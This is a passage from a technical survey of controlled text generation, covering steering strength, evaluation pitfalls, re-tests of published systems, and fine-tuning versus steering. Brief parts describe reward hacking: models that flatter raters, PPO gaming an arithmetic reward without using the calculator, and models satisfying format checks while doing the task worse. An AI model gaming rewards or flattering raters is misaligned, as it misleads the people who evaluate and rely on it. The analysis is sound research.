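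All of these stand-ins need a rule that a small automaton can check, which excludes attributes such as tone or agreement with a summary.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model predicts every position in a text at once, rather than writing from left to right. It starts with every position blank, makes its predictions, keeps some of them and blanks out the rest, then repeats this until the text is complete. Within one step, it chooses each token independently of the others, so the text can break a rule even when each choice looks reasonable. For example, suppose a text must consist of one digit and one decimal point. In the first position, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "." a probability of 0.4. In the second, it gives "1" 0.3 and "." 0.7. Independent choices then break the rule by producing ".." 28% of the time and "11" 18% of the time.

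Independence also makes exact calculation possible. The valid texts "1." and ".1" have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.78 and 0.22. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) do this calculation for whole texts by working backwards through an automaton. They don't need a stand-in because the model's own predictions within a step are simple enough.

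With a deterministic automaton, each step samples exactly from the model's current predictions, restricted to valid texts. The finished texts are still not exact samples from the model's overall distribution conditioned on the rule, because the method corrects each step separately, as locally constrained decoding does. With a nondeterministic automaton, even the individual steps are approximate, because a text that the automaton can accept in several ways gets extra weight.

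The method greatly improved structured output. These are accuracies for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, when it samples at random:

| Task | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls, JSON format | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Function calls, Python format | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 35.2% | 100% |

In a test on function calls, the method took about 4% longer. The arithmetic result is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the automaton accepts only calculations that reach the target. The Sudoku automaton enforces only the layout and the given numbers, so the model still had to find the solution. The benefit can disappear when the rule reveals little about the answer. On mathematical word problems, another diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, scored 49.6% without the method and 49.2% with it when the model always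 chose the most likely tokens.

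## Setting the strength and checking the result

Every steering method has a setting for its strength, such as the step size in PPLM, the exponent on the attribute scores in GeDi or α in DExperts. No single value suits every model, attribute and prompt, so users have to find a good one by experiment.

### Raising the strength in steps

The same procedure works for all of these methods:

1. Collect several hundred prompts like those the system will receive, and put half of them aside.
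2. Generate texts at strength zero, with the sampling settings that the later steps will use.
3. Measure how many texts have the attribute, how fluent and varied they are, and how well they fit their prompts.
4. Raise the strength a little, generate texts from the same prompts and measure again. Continue until the text clearly breaks down.
5. Read a few dozen texts from each step.
6. Choose a strength and test it once on the other half of the prompts.

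Running at strength zero is a useful check on the software, because the output should match the plain model's. It also shows how often the attribute appears without steering. Step 6 uses fresh prompts because the best score out of ten strengths is usually partly luck. If 70 out of 100 texts have the attribute, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so comparing neighbouring strengths takes several hundred texts.

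Liu and colleagues set α for sentiment by trying values from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. They chose 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text because, around those values, further losses of fluency brought smaller gains in the target sentiment.

They could not tune PPLM as carefully because it was slow. For toxicity, they tried several settings on only 20 prompts and chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the original value. They did not repeat the search for sentiment. Their list of settings suggests they used 0.20 there too, which would be nearly seven times the original value for sentiment. A step size that large may explain why PPLM's perplexity was 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative steering, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2.

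Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested a range of strengths for *steering vectors*. To make one, they ran a model on 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the attribute, and averaged the differences between its internal activations. While the model writes, the program adds this average, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations. The models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. These are the results for the smallest Llama 3 model on news:

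| Average score | λ = −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The same strength λ affects attributes very differently. Sentiment changes steadily as λ increases, while toxicity does not change until λ reaches 2, probably because of safety training. Reading difficulty falls at λ = 1 but rises again at λ = 2, where the scores are also twice as spread out. A reversal like this often means that the text is becoming incoherent and the scorer can no longer measure it reliably.

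Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced the strength needed. With an instruction, steering a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model at a strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment of its text as much as steering at about 1.5 did without one. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the steering whenever the activations already matched the attribute well. This damaged the text less but weakened the control.

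### What failure looks like on the page

Braun and colleagues found that the summaries failed in two stages as the strength rose. First, the models invented facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with it. The invented facts are harder to spot than the repetition because they can appear in fluent sentences. For example, a summary of an article about the library closure, steered to be cheerful, might include a false claim that the council saved the library. When a summary must be faithful to the article, someone therefore has to check each detail against it.

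A steered text can also lose the subject of its prompt. Liu and colleagues built an experimental system that rewrites sentences in a different tone. It turned a review that praised a restaurant's food but complained about "horrible staff" into "A very nice restaurant". The result is positive and fluent, but it leaves out almost everything the customer wrote.

To catch losses in quality, Liu and colleagues asked people whether each continuation sounded natural, stayed relevant to its prompt and followed logically from it. When positive prompts had to be continued with negative text, GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment but did much worse on relevance and fluency.

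Text can also drift towards the material that the classifier or expert was trained on, as when GeDi's smaller model turned stories into film reviews. Counting words such as "film", "actor" and "plot" before and after steering is a quick test for this.

### Why the steering classifier cannot be the judge

Suppose that 10% of a model's texts are cheerful. A classifier accepts 90% of the cheerful texts and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, it accepts 90 cheerful ones and 45 others. Perfect conditioning on this classifier therefore produces only texts that the classifier accepts, but a reader would find only two thirds of them cheerful.

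A second classifier that had the same error rates but made its mistakes on different texts would accept about 62% of the texts, close to the true share. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept far too many. Gradient methods make this worse because they tend to produce texts that the first classifier wrongly accepts.

Checking the result with a different classifier is not enough if that classifier was trained on the same data as the models used for steering. The classifier used to score DExperts at 94% on positive sentiment was trained on film reviews, as were DExperts' expert models. Human raters also preferred DExperts' texts, so the improvement is real, but the 94% may be too high.

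### What perplexity and distinct n-gram counts miss

Perplexity penalizes good writing that uses rare words. Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz compared it with another measure, SLOR, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. SLOR corrects for how common the words are:

SLOR = (log probability of the text − sum of the log probabilities of its tokens without context) ÷ number of tokens

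Suppose a sentence of common words has an average log probability of −3 per token in context and −8 without context. For a sentence of rarer words, the averages are −4 and −11. The second sentence has higher perplexity (55 against 20) but also higher SLOR (7 against 5), because context raises the log probability of its words more.

The choice of measure greatly affected how instruction-trained models scored. In the sentiment test, texts by Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model, had an average perplexity of 1,911, compared with 30 for PPLM. Their SLOR scores were nearly the same, at 12.7 and 12.9. The other systems ranked almost the same on both measures.

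Neither perplexity nor SLOR reliably detects repetition. CTRL had the lowest perplexity and the highest SLOR of all the systems in the topic test, yet only 4.2% of the word pairs in its texts were distinct, compared with 36.2% for PPLM and 61.9% for GeDi. Part of this gap comes from length, because CTRL's texts could be up to 256 tokens long and PPLM's only 50, and a larger body of text repeats more pairs. These percentages are therefore comparable only between equal amounts of text.

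Distinct counts don't detect nonsense, because a random string of words has hardly any repeated pairs. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment test, PPLM had slightly higher counts than plain GPT-2 even though PPLM's perplexity was very high. They traced the high perplexity to occasional texts with extreme values. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 11,000, the average is about 140, so it helps to report the median too and to read the worst texts.

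### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz ran the same tests on 12 systems. They searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 44 methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten came with both code and trained models. They kept eight of those ten and added PPLM, CTRL and two instruction-trained models, Falcon and Llama 2.

The prompts came from four sets: 35 openings from the PPLM paper, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. Three classifiers judged each attribute, and the table gives their average. The overall scores mostly reflect the web openings, which make up 69% of the prompts.

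| System | Intended sentiment | Intended topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG (learned prefixes) | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup (learned prefixes) | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction with two examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B, plain instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% (science only) |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – |
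| CAT-PAW (strength varies by token) | 61.1% | 62.0% (science only) |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% (no world news) |

DExperts' score is exactly what a system would get by ignoring the request. The test asks for positive and negative text equally often, so such a system is right half the time, whatever it writes. Lorandi and Belz don't explain the result, but they list α = 0 as the setting for DExperts. At that value the expert and anti-expert have no effect, and the system is plain GPT-2 Large. The score therefore almost certainly doesn't measure how well DExperts works.

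The topic column is also hard to compare across systems. GeDi was tested on world news, sports, business, and science and technology. PPLM had word lists only for science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system. CTRL had to use its "Fitness" code for sports. GeDi also had an advantage because its topic model and all three topic classifiers were trained on news articles with the same four labels.

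The three sentiment classifiers sometimes disagreed; for example, they scored GeDi at 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. Taking a majority vote instead of an average would have moved GeDi from third place to first. The lowest score came from a classifier that often fails to recognize positive reviews, and GeDi did worst on positive text.

The two examples in Llama 2's longer prompt were poor, which probably hurt its score. The example of negative writing was a neutral sentence about a company's plan to fly a sail in 2016. Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

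In the keyword task, each text had to include four given words. BOLT included at least one of them in 99% of its texts but all four in only 27%. C BART, a model trained to insert required words, included all four every time, but its texts scored low on fluency.

### Two attributes at once

Researchers often report the average of two success rates when a text has to meet two conditions. Lorandi and Belz also counted how often both were met in the same text:

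| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2, plain instruction | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon, plain instruction | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

An average near 75% can mean that almost half of the texts fail. The last column is close to the product of the two separate rates (for PPLM, 0.597 × 0.866 = 0.517). If this pattern held for a summary with ten details, and the system got each detail right 90% of the time, only about 35% of the articles would be completely correct.

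Lorandi and Belz call PPLM the best system here, but Prior CTG scores slightly higher in their table. Multi CTG, which learns a separate prefix for each attribute, scored at chance on sentiment (one in two), topic (one in four) and both together (one in eight). As with DExperts, this looks more like a fault in the test than a weakness of the method.

### Speed, and agreement with the original results

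For sentiment, PPLM took 37 seconds per text, BOLT 23, GeDi 2.8 and Llama 2 with a plain instruction 1.9. For keywords, BOLT took almost five minutes per text. Llama 2 used 138 GB of memory, GeDi 9.4 GB and PPLM 1.5 GB. The systems wrote texts of different lengths and did not all run on the same hardware, so only the large differences in speed are meaningful.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that most systems did worse than their developers had reported. They could compare eight results:

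| System | Attribute | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five results fell and three rose. Excluding DExperts, the average score rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The table shows that published scores are a poor guide to what another team will measure, but it does not show that they are generally too high.

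Small differences in set-up can explain some of the changes. According to the list of input formats, PPLM received the attribute's name before each opening, which works as a small prompt. Most systems ran with their developers' default settings and were not tuned for the new prompts. No human judges rated the text, so the scores don't measure whether readers would have noticed the attribute or liked the text.

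### When only the classifier sees the attribute

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) describe a failure in *concept-bottleneck* models that is invisible during training. In these models, an encoder turns a text into a short list of numbers called a concept code, small classifiers predict the text's attributes from the code, and a generator learns to reconstruct the text from it. To get a new text with chosen attributes, someone has to supply a suitable code.

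Classifier inversion, the obvious way to set the control code, adjusts the code until the classifiers report the desired attributes. It was tested on writing restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine, tense and "gender" (a label for writing style). The classifiers reported the desired attributes and all the training measures looked healthy, but the generated texts scored at chance. With five cuisines and two options for each of the other attributes, random guessing is right 42.5% of the time on average.

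| How the program chooses the code | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion with a penalty for unusual codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predicted average code for these attributes | 67.7% | 81.7% |

Inversion fails because the classifiers accept many codes that no real text would produce, while the generator was trained only on codes from real texts. The inverted codes were more than three times as far from the centre of the training codes as a typical review's code, and they disturbed Llama's internal activations about 40 times as strongly. The output was either repetitive text or fluent text on another subject. A language model judged 20 of these texts and rated none of them as a fluent review.

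The penalty keeps the code close to those of real reviews, much as PPLM's KL term keeps GPT-2 close to its usual behaviour. A simpler method worked best, in which a small network learned to predict the average code of reviews with a given combination of attributes. Averaging also removes the quirks of individual reviews. On combinations missing from training, a version built on GPT-2 medium reached 61.5%, below the best published result of 68.7% for a model of that size.

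The finding applies directly only to concept-bottleneck models, which are not fixed models because their generators need some extra training. But Bing and Shao also quote earlier results for fixed-model methods on the same task, in which PPLM (42.5%) and FUDGE (41.7%) scored at chance level too. In those earlier tests, the method that Lorandi and Belz call Multi CTG scored 67.1%, which supports the view that a faulty set-up caused its chance-level score in Lorandi and Belz's re-test.

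### Side effects of steering away from toxicity

Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities and in text written by members of racial minorities. A system that steers by such a classifier will avoid harmless text of this kind as well as toxic text.

Stronger steering amplifies a classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier gives most harmless sentences a 0.98 chance of being non-toxic, but gives harmless sentences about a minority only 0.70. Weighting texts by these scores reduces the second group to 71% of its original frequency relative to the first. Steering harder by raising the scores to the fifth power reduces it to 19%.

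If the judge has the same bias, the average toxicity score falls as these sentences disappear, so the loss can be mistaken for an improvement. Counting harmless mentions of each group before and after steering can reveal the loss. Another check is to measure how much steering raises the perplexity of existing harmless text by and about these groups, compared with other text. Human labels help, but annotators can also misjudge an unfamiliar dialect or a slur that a group has reclaimed.

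Braun and colleagues found that steering a model towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, although steering sentiment hardly changed toxicity. Steering away from toxicity might therefore also suppress gloomy but harmless writing, such as an honest account of an illness. Braun and colleagues could not measure any benefit from removing toxicity because their summaries contained almost none to begin with.

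### Testing the model and testing the service

DExperts can make GPT-2 Large's output far more positive without changing the model's weights. Someone who tests a released model therefore learns little about the output of a service that steers the same model during generation.

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) argues that outputs alone cannot show where a bias comes from. To prove this, let P be a model's next-token probabilities and Q any other set of probabilities over tokens the model could produce. Adding log(Q ÷ P) to each logit changes P into exactly Q. A company could also train a different model that gives Q without steering. The steered model and the trained model would produce the same text with the same probabilities, so users could not tell them apart however many questions they asked.

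Suppose a model recommends one brand of library software 40% of the time and its rival 60% of the time. Adding 0.405 to the first brand's logit and subtracting 0.405 from the second's reverses these figures. Both brands still appear, and there is no hidden instruction for a user to extract. Camargo calls it "Probability Placement" when a company sells such a change to an advertiser without telling users.

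An auditor can still detect a preference by asking the service many times to compare the two brands, in both orders. If the released model is available, the auditor can run it on the same questions to see whether the service behaves differently. But a difference could come from steering, a hidden instruction, retrieved documents or another version of the weights. The company can also change its steering at any time, so a test result may be out of date a week later.

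Camargo suggests that secure hardware could sign a record of the weights, steering rules and sampling settings in use. Auditors could then confirm that a service runs what its owner declares, but they would still have to decide whether the declared steering is acceptable. Camargo discusses what is technically possible and presents no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial purposes.

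## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Instruction-trained models can now usually write on a topic, in a certain tone or to fit a summary when asked, so prompting has displaced most steering for topic and tone. Steering and fine-tuning still matter when prompting is unreliable or too expensive over many texts, or when the output must obey a strict rule.

### What each option requires

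| | Prompting | Reweighting tokens | Steering vectors | Fine-tuning | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Next-token probabilities | Weights | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | Next-token probabilities, or a provider's structured-output mode |
| Labelled data | None, or a few examples | Hundreds of texts or more | About 100 pairs | From about 70 texts | None; someone writes a formal rule |
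| Cost once | Writing the prompt | Training a small model | Running the model on the pairs | A training run | Compiling the rule |
| Extra cost in use | Reading the instruction for each text | 58% more time per token with GeDi | Almost none | None | Almost none |
| Adding an attribute | Add a sentence | Train another classifier and multiply the scores | Compute another vector and add it | Train again | Combine the rules |
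| Drift from the original model | Depends on the wording | Grows with the strength | Grows with the strength | Towards the training texts | Can distort proportions |
| Guarantee | None | Right proportions in the limit, with sequential Monte Carlo | None | None | Every finished text obeys the rule |

Access to the model often determines the choice. A customer who receives only finished text from a company's servers can prompt the model, or generate several drafts and keep the best.

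If several methods are available, the choice can depend on how much each one drifts from the intended kind of text. GeDi's smaller model turned stories into film reviews after fine-tuning. FUDGE and PPLM each beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in tests. These comparisons used old models and small training sets, so they do not show that steering generally beats fine-tuning.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

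Fine-tuning costs more at the start, while most steering methods cost more for every token. If both work equally well, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = (F − S) ÷ c

tokens. F is the cost of fine-tuning, S is the cost of preparing the steering method, and c is the extra cost of each steered token.

Suppose a processor costs 2 dollars an hour, fine-tuning costs 150 dollars (about what Duval and colleagues spent on their novel-writing model) and training GeDi's smaller model costs 20 dollars. GeDi added 0.035 seconds per token, or about 0.0000194 dollars. The 130-dollar difference in training cost therefore covers roughly 6.7 million tokens (130 ÷ 0.0000194), or 67,000 texts of 100 tokens each, after which fine-tuning is cheaper. PPLM's classifier costs almost nothing to train, but PPLM added about 3.06 seconds per token, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 880 texts.

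A prompt adds to the cost of every text, because the model has to read the instruction each time. At 1 dollar per million input tokens, a 200-token instruction costs 0.0002 dollars per text, so fine-tuning that costs 150 dollars pays for itself after 750,000 texts. Some providers charge more per token for a fine-tuned model, which reduces the saving from dropping the instruction. If the surcharge exceeds that saving, fine-tuning never recovers its cost.

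### Two worked choices

Suppose a shop wants 5 million cheerful product descriptions, and a teacher wants stories in fifty different tones, with 20 stories for each. Every text is 100 tokens long. At the prices above, these are the costs in addition to ordinary generation:

| Method | One attribute, 5 million texts | Fifty attributes, 20 texts each |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | $1,000 | $0.20 |
| GeDi | $9,700 | $1,000 |
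| PPLM | $849,000 | $170 |
| Fine-tuning, once per attribute | $150 | $7,500 |

Fine-tuning is cheapest for the shop, but it saves only 850 dollars compared with prompting, and checking the tuned model could easily cost more than that. If a short instruction works, the shop should probably keep it. If the shop needs a 2,000-token style guide with examples, prompting costs 10,000 dollars and fine-tuning is clearly worth trying. The shop can generate a few thousand descriptions with the long prompt, have people remove the bad ones, and fine-tune on the rest. Because these examples come from the model, they should cause less drift than text from elsewhere.

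The teacher should use prompts if the model follows instructions. If it doesn't, PPLM would need fewer resources overall than GeDi, despite being slow, because it needs so little training. The teacher could also fine-tune one model on text with fifty control codes, as Schiller and colleagues did for arguments. That takes only one training run, but it requires labelled text for every tone and more training to add another. If the teacher wants to combine two tones, a prompt can name both, but a model with codes may never have seen that pair in training, since fifty tones form 1,225 pairs.

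### Fine-tuning as a form of conditioning

Reinforcement learning tunes a model by letting it write texts, scoring them with a reward and making high-scoring texts more likely. Left to itself, this process favours the single text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

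objective = average reward − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The penalty weight β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must bring. The distribution that maximizes the objective is

P*(text) = P(text) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where P is the original model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward and putting the result into the objective gives

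objective = β × log Z − β × KL(tuned model, P*)

The first term is the same for every tuned model. The second term is zero when the tuned model equals P* and negative otherwise, so P* is the best possible tuned model.

Suppose 20% of a model's texts are cheerful, and the reward is 1 for a cheerful text and 0 for any other. With β = 1, the formula raises the share of cheerful texts to 40%. With β = 0.25, it raises the share to 93%. The formula boosts every cheerful text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and the result approaches exact conditioning as β approaches zero. At β = 0, however, the objective doesn't preserve those relative probabilities, so a model that always wrote the same cheerful text would score as well as one that wrote many different cheerful texts.

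The same formula works for graded scores. If the reward is log P(a | text) and β is 1, then by Bayes' rule P* is the original model conditioned on the attribute. With a β of 0.2, the formula raises P(a | text), the classifier's score for a finished text, to the fifth power.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and steering are two ways of approximating a target distribution. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reproduce that distribution, while rejection sampling, weighted decoding and PPLM try to sample from it with the original weights. Bad output can therefore come from a reward that describes the wrong target or from a method that approximates the right target badly, and more training can fix only the second problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the same equivalence to imitate reinforcement learning by sampling from models whose weights are not available.

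Real training may stop far from P*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematical result but notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the quality that the score was meant to measure. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in some experiments, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

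### Conditions that a prompt cannot express

For a model without instruction training, a prompt only fixes some of the tokens, and no set of fixed tokens can express "people would rate this text as positive" or "this text contains a valid chess game". A reward can express both, because it only has to score finished texts. It can also imitate any prompt by adding points for each required token in the correct position. If the reward for each correct token is 10β, each one multiplies a text's probability by about 22,000. In principle, then, fine-tuning can impose every condition that a prompt can, and many others.

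In practice, fine-tuning requires the model to sometimes meet the desired condition during training, which rules out conditions such as opening with the prime factors of a huge number. It suits properties that are easy to judge and not too rare, and a prompt can make a rare property more common before training starts. Prompts such as "Write a story without violence" now work because earlier instruction fine-tuning taught models to treat such sentences as conditions on what follows.

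The main worry is how a condition learned from rewards carries over to new situations. A model rewarded for positive text might learn to write as if people were kinder than its original training data suggested, or as if the law allowed people to publish only positive things. Both fit the reward, but in a story about neighbours after a flood, the first would make acts of kindness more likely, while the second could make them rarer by implying a society with little trust. The formula for P* gives every text a definite probability, but a network learns from a limited sample and has to extrapolate to the rest. To find out what it has learned, developers need to test it on subjects and kinds of text that were absent from training.

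Experiments with simpler conditions show that the worry is reasonable. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints that a program can check, and followed unfamiliar ones less well. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained models on two kinds of reward. A reward that checked only words and formatting often led models to satisfy the checks while doing the task worse, and barely improved their results on documents with other requirements. A reward that mostly checked whether each section contained the requested content was much less vulnerable to this problem. Only the first reward worsened results on a harder outside test.

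### Learning from ratings without maximizing them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgements and then tunes the language model to score well on it. Conditional training instead turns the judgements into control codes, such as CTRL's star ratings or the "good" and "bad" tags used in pretraining. The user then prompts the model with the code for a high rating.

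One argument for conditional training is the variety of its output. It tries to reproduce the full range of texts that people rated highly, while RLHF with a small KL penalty removes differences between texts whenever they affect the reward. Variety is useful for a writer who wants ten openings to choose from, or for a program that suggests several ways to finish a sentence.

Conditional training also lets the user ask for a score that is high but not extreme. Suppose one text in ten scores 8 out of 10, and 1% of those texts earn the score by flattering the rater. Only one text in ten thousand scores 10, and half of those do so by flattery. Asking for an 8 then produces flattery 1% of the time, while asking for a 10 produces it half the time. A method that pushes for the highest possible score will tend to produce flattery.

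By the formula for P*, both methods have the same target if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of a high rating and β is 1. The objection about variety therefore applies to RLHF with a weak penalty. It may still matter in practice, since developers choose the penalty to get good scores and training may not reach the target.

Conditional training also has drawbacks. The model must learn what texts at every rating look like, which is harder than learning to write good ones, and its results tend to be somewhat worse. It still exploits raters' mistakes, and does so more as the requested score rises. Variety also matters less for a system that acts in the world, where one good plan may be enough. Developers may also want to correct how a model generalizes, even where that means departing from its training texts. RLHF seems better suited to that than conditional training, which is designed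 to reproduce those texts.

Loss of variety is a problem in current models. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. The models had large vocabularies and many rhymes available but relied heavily on a few words, openings and rhymes. They did not compare RLHF with conditional training, so their results cannot show how much of this repetition comes from reward maximization.

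### Training a model to sample in the right proportions

Fine-tuning can also aim directly at a distribution that is too hard to sample from token by token. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, do this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. A draft could stop at many points, and the probabilities of stopping at any two of them should have the same ratio as the rewards:

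P(stop after i tokens) ÷ P(stop after j tokens) = reward after i tokens ÷ reward after j tokens

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If they match for every possible draft, the proportions are correct.

In a simple test, a model with six billion parameters had to generate a random whole number from 0 to 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from equal probabilities. Training with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, taught it to give valid numbers, but their probabilities remained very uneven because every valid number earned the same reward, however often the model produced it. The GFlowNet method reduced the divergence to about 0.0001.

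A second test comes closer to writing from a summary. Given the first three sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story, the model had to write the missing one. The reward was the probability that a version of GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on such stories, gave to the whole story. The method therefore needed no separate classifier. It trained on 900 stories, and these are the results on 100 new ones:

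| Method | Similarity to the real sentence (BERTScore) | Rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

In principle, the same training could use the probability of an article followed by "TL;DR:" and the library summary. But a whole article gives the program far more possibilities to explore than one sentence, and Hu and colleagues did not try this approach.

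They also treated reasoning as the missing text between a question and its answer. In one task, the six-billion-parameter model decided whether a sentence about a film was fact or opinion by writing ten possible reasons and taking a majority vote. With ten labelled examples, this method was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

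The largest gains came in addition and subtraction, where the model could use a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

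PPO found sequences that scored well but did not use the calculator properly. The reward measured reasoning poorly, and maximizing it exposed the faults. Current models solve such problems easily, so the comparison between training methods matters more than the scores. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues say that their training method is slower than ordinary fine-tuning, has trouble finding good texts in hard problems, and produces models that each handle only one task.

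### Prompts against steering vectors

Prompting was already competitive with older steering methods on models from 2023. In the 2026 re-test, Llama 2 with a plain instruction nearly matched GeDi on sentiment but was far behind on topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison on two instruction-trained Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. Methods that needed training had up to 144 examples per concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on their use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

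The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating makes it low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method that forces a concept into text therefore scores 0 if the text no longer answers the request.

The table gives results for one layer of each model. LoReFT trains small changes to the activations, and LoRA trains small additions to the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features that can each be turned up or down. The last row shows a later method from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026).

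| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Steering that varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting gained much more from the larger model than fine-tuning did. Steering vectors did poorly partly because every increase in their strength made the answers less relevant. Prompting had an advantage in this comparison because the Gemma models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and a stronger language model wrote the prompts.

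Later work has narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose autoencoder features by their effect on the output, which nearly tripled their scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled the features with tags from online forums and came close to LoRA's performance, but not to that of prompting. They describe this kind of steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

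Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method did outperform prompting. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas adding a fixed vector changes them equally at every token. Their method adjusts the steering strength at each token based on the activations there, and is trained to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces. On the smaller model, its answers contained the concept more reliably than prompted ones but were noticeably less relevant.

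They also tested instructions about format, such as writing in a given number of sections. These are the percentages of answers that followed the instruction:

| Model | Prompt alone | Best steering alone | Prompt with one-layer steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

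The combination followed instructions best on all four models but lowered coherence by up to six points out of 100. Steering alone was at a disadvantage because some instructions contained a number, and one steering direction cannot represent both the instruction to use sections and the number of sections. The models are all small by current standards, so the benefit may be smaller in models that follow prompts more reliably.

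### Where prompts still fail

Exact length is difficult because a model has to plan its ending while it writes. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, tested seven models on requests that a program could check:

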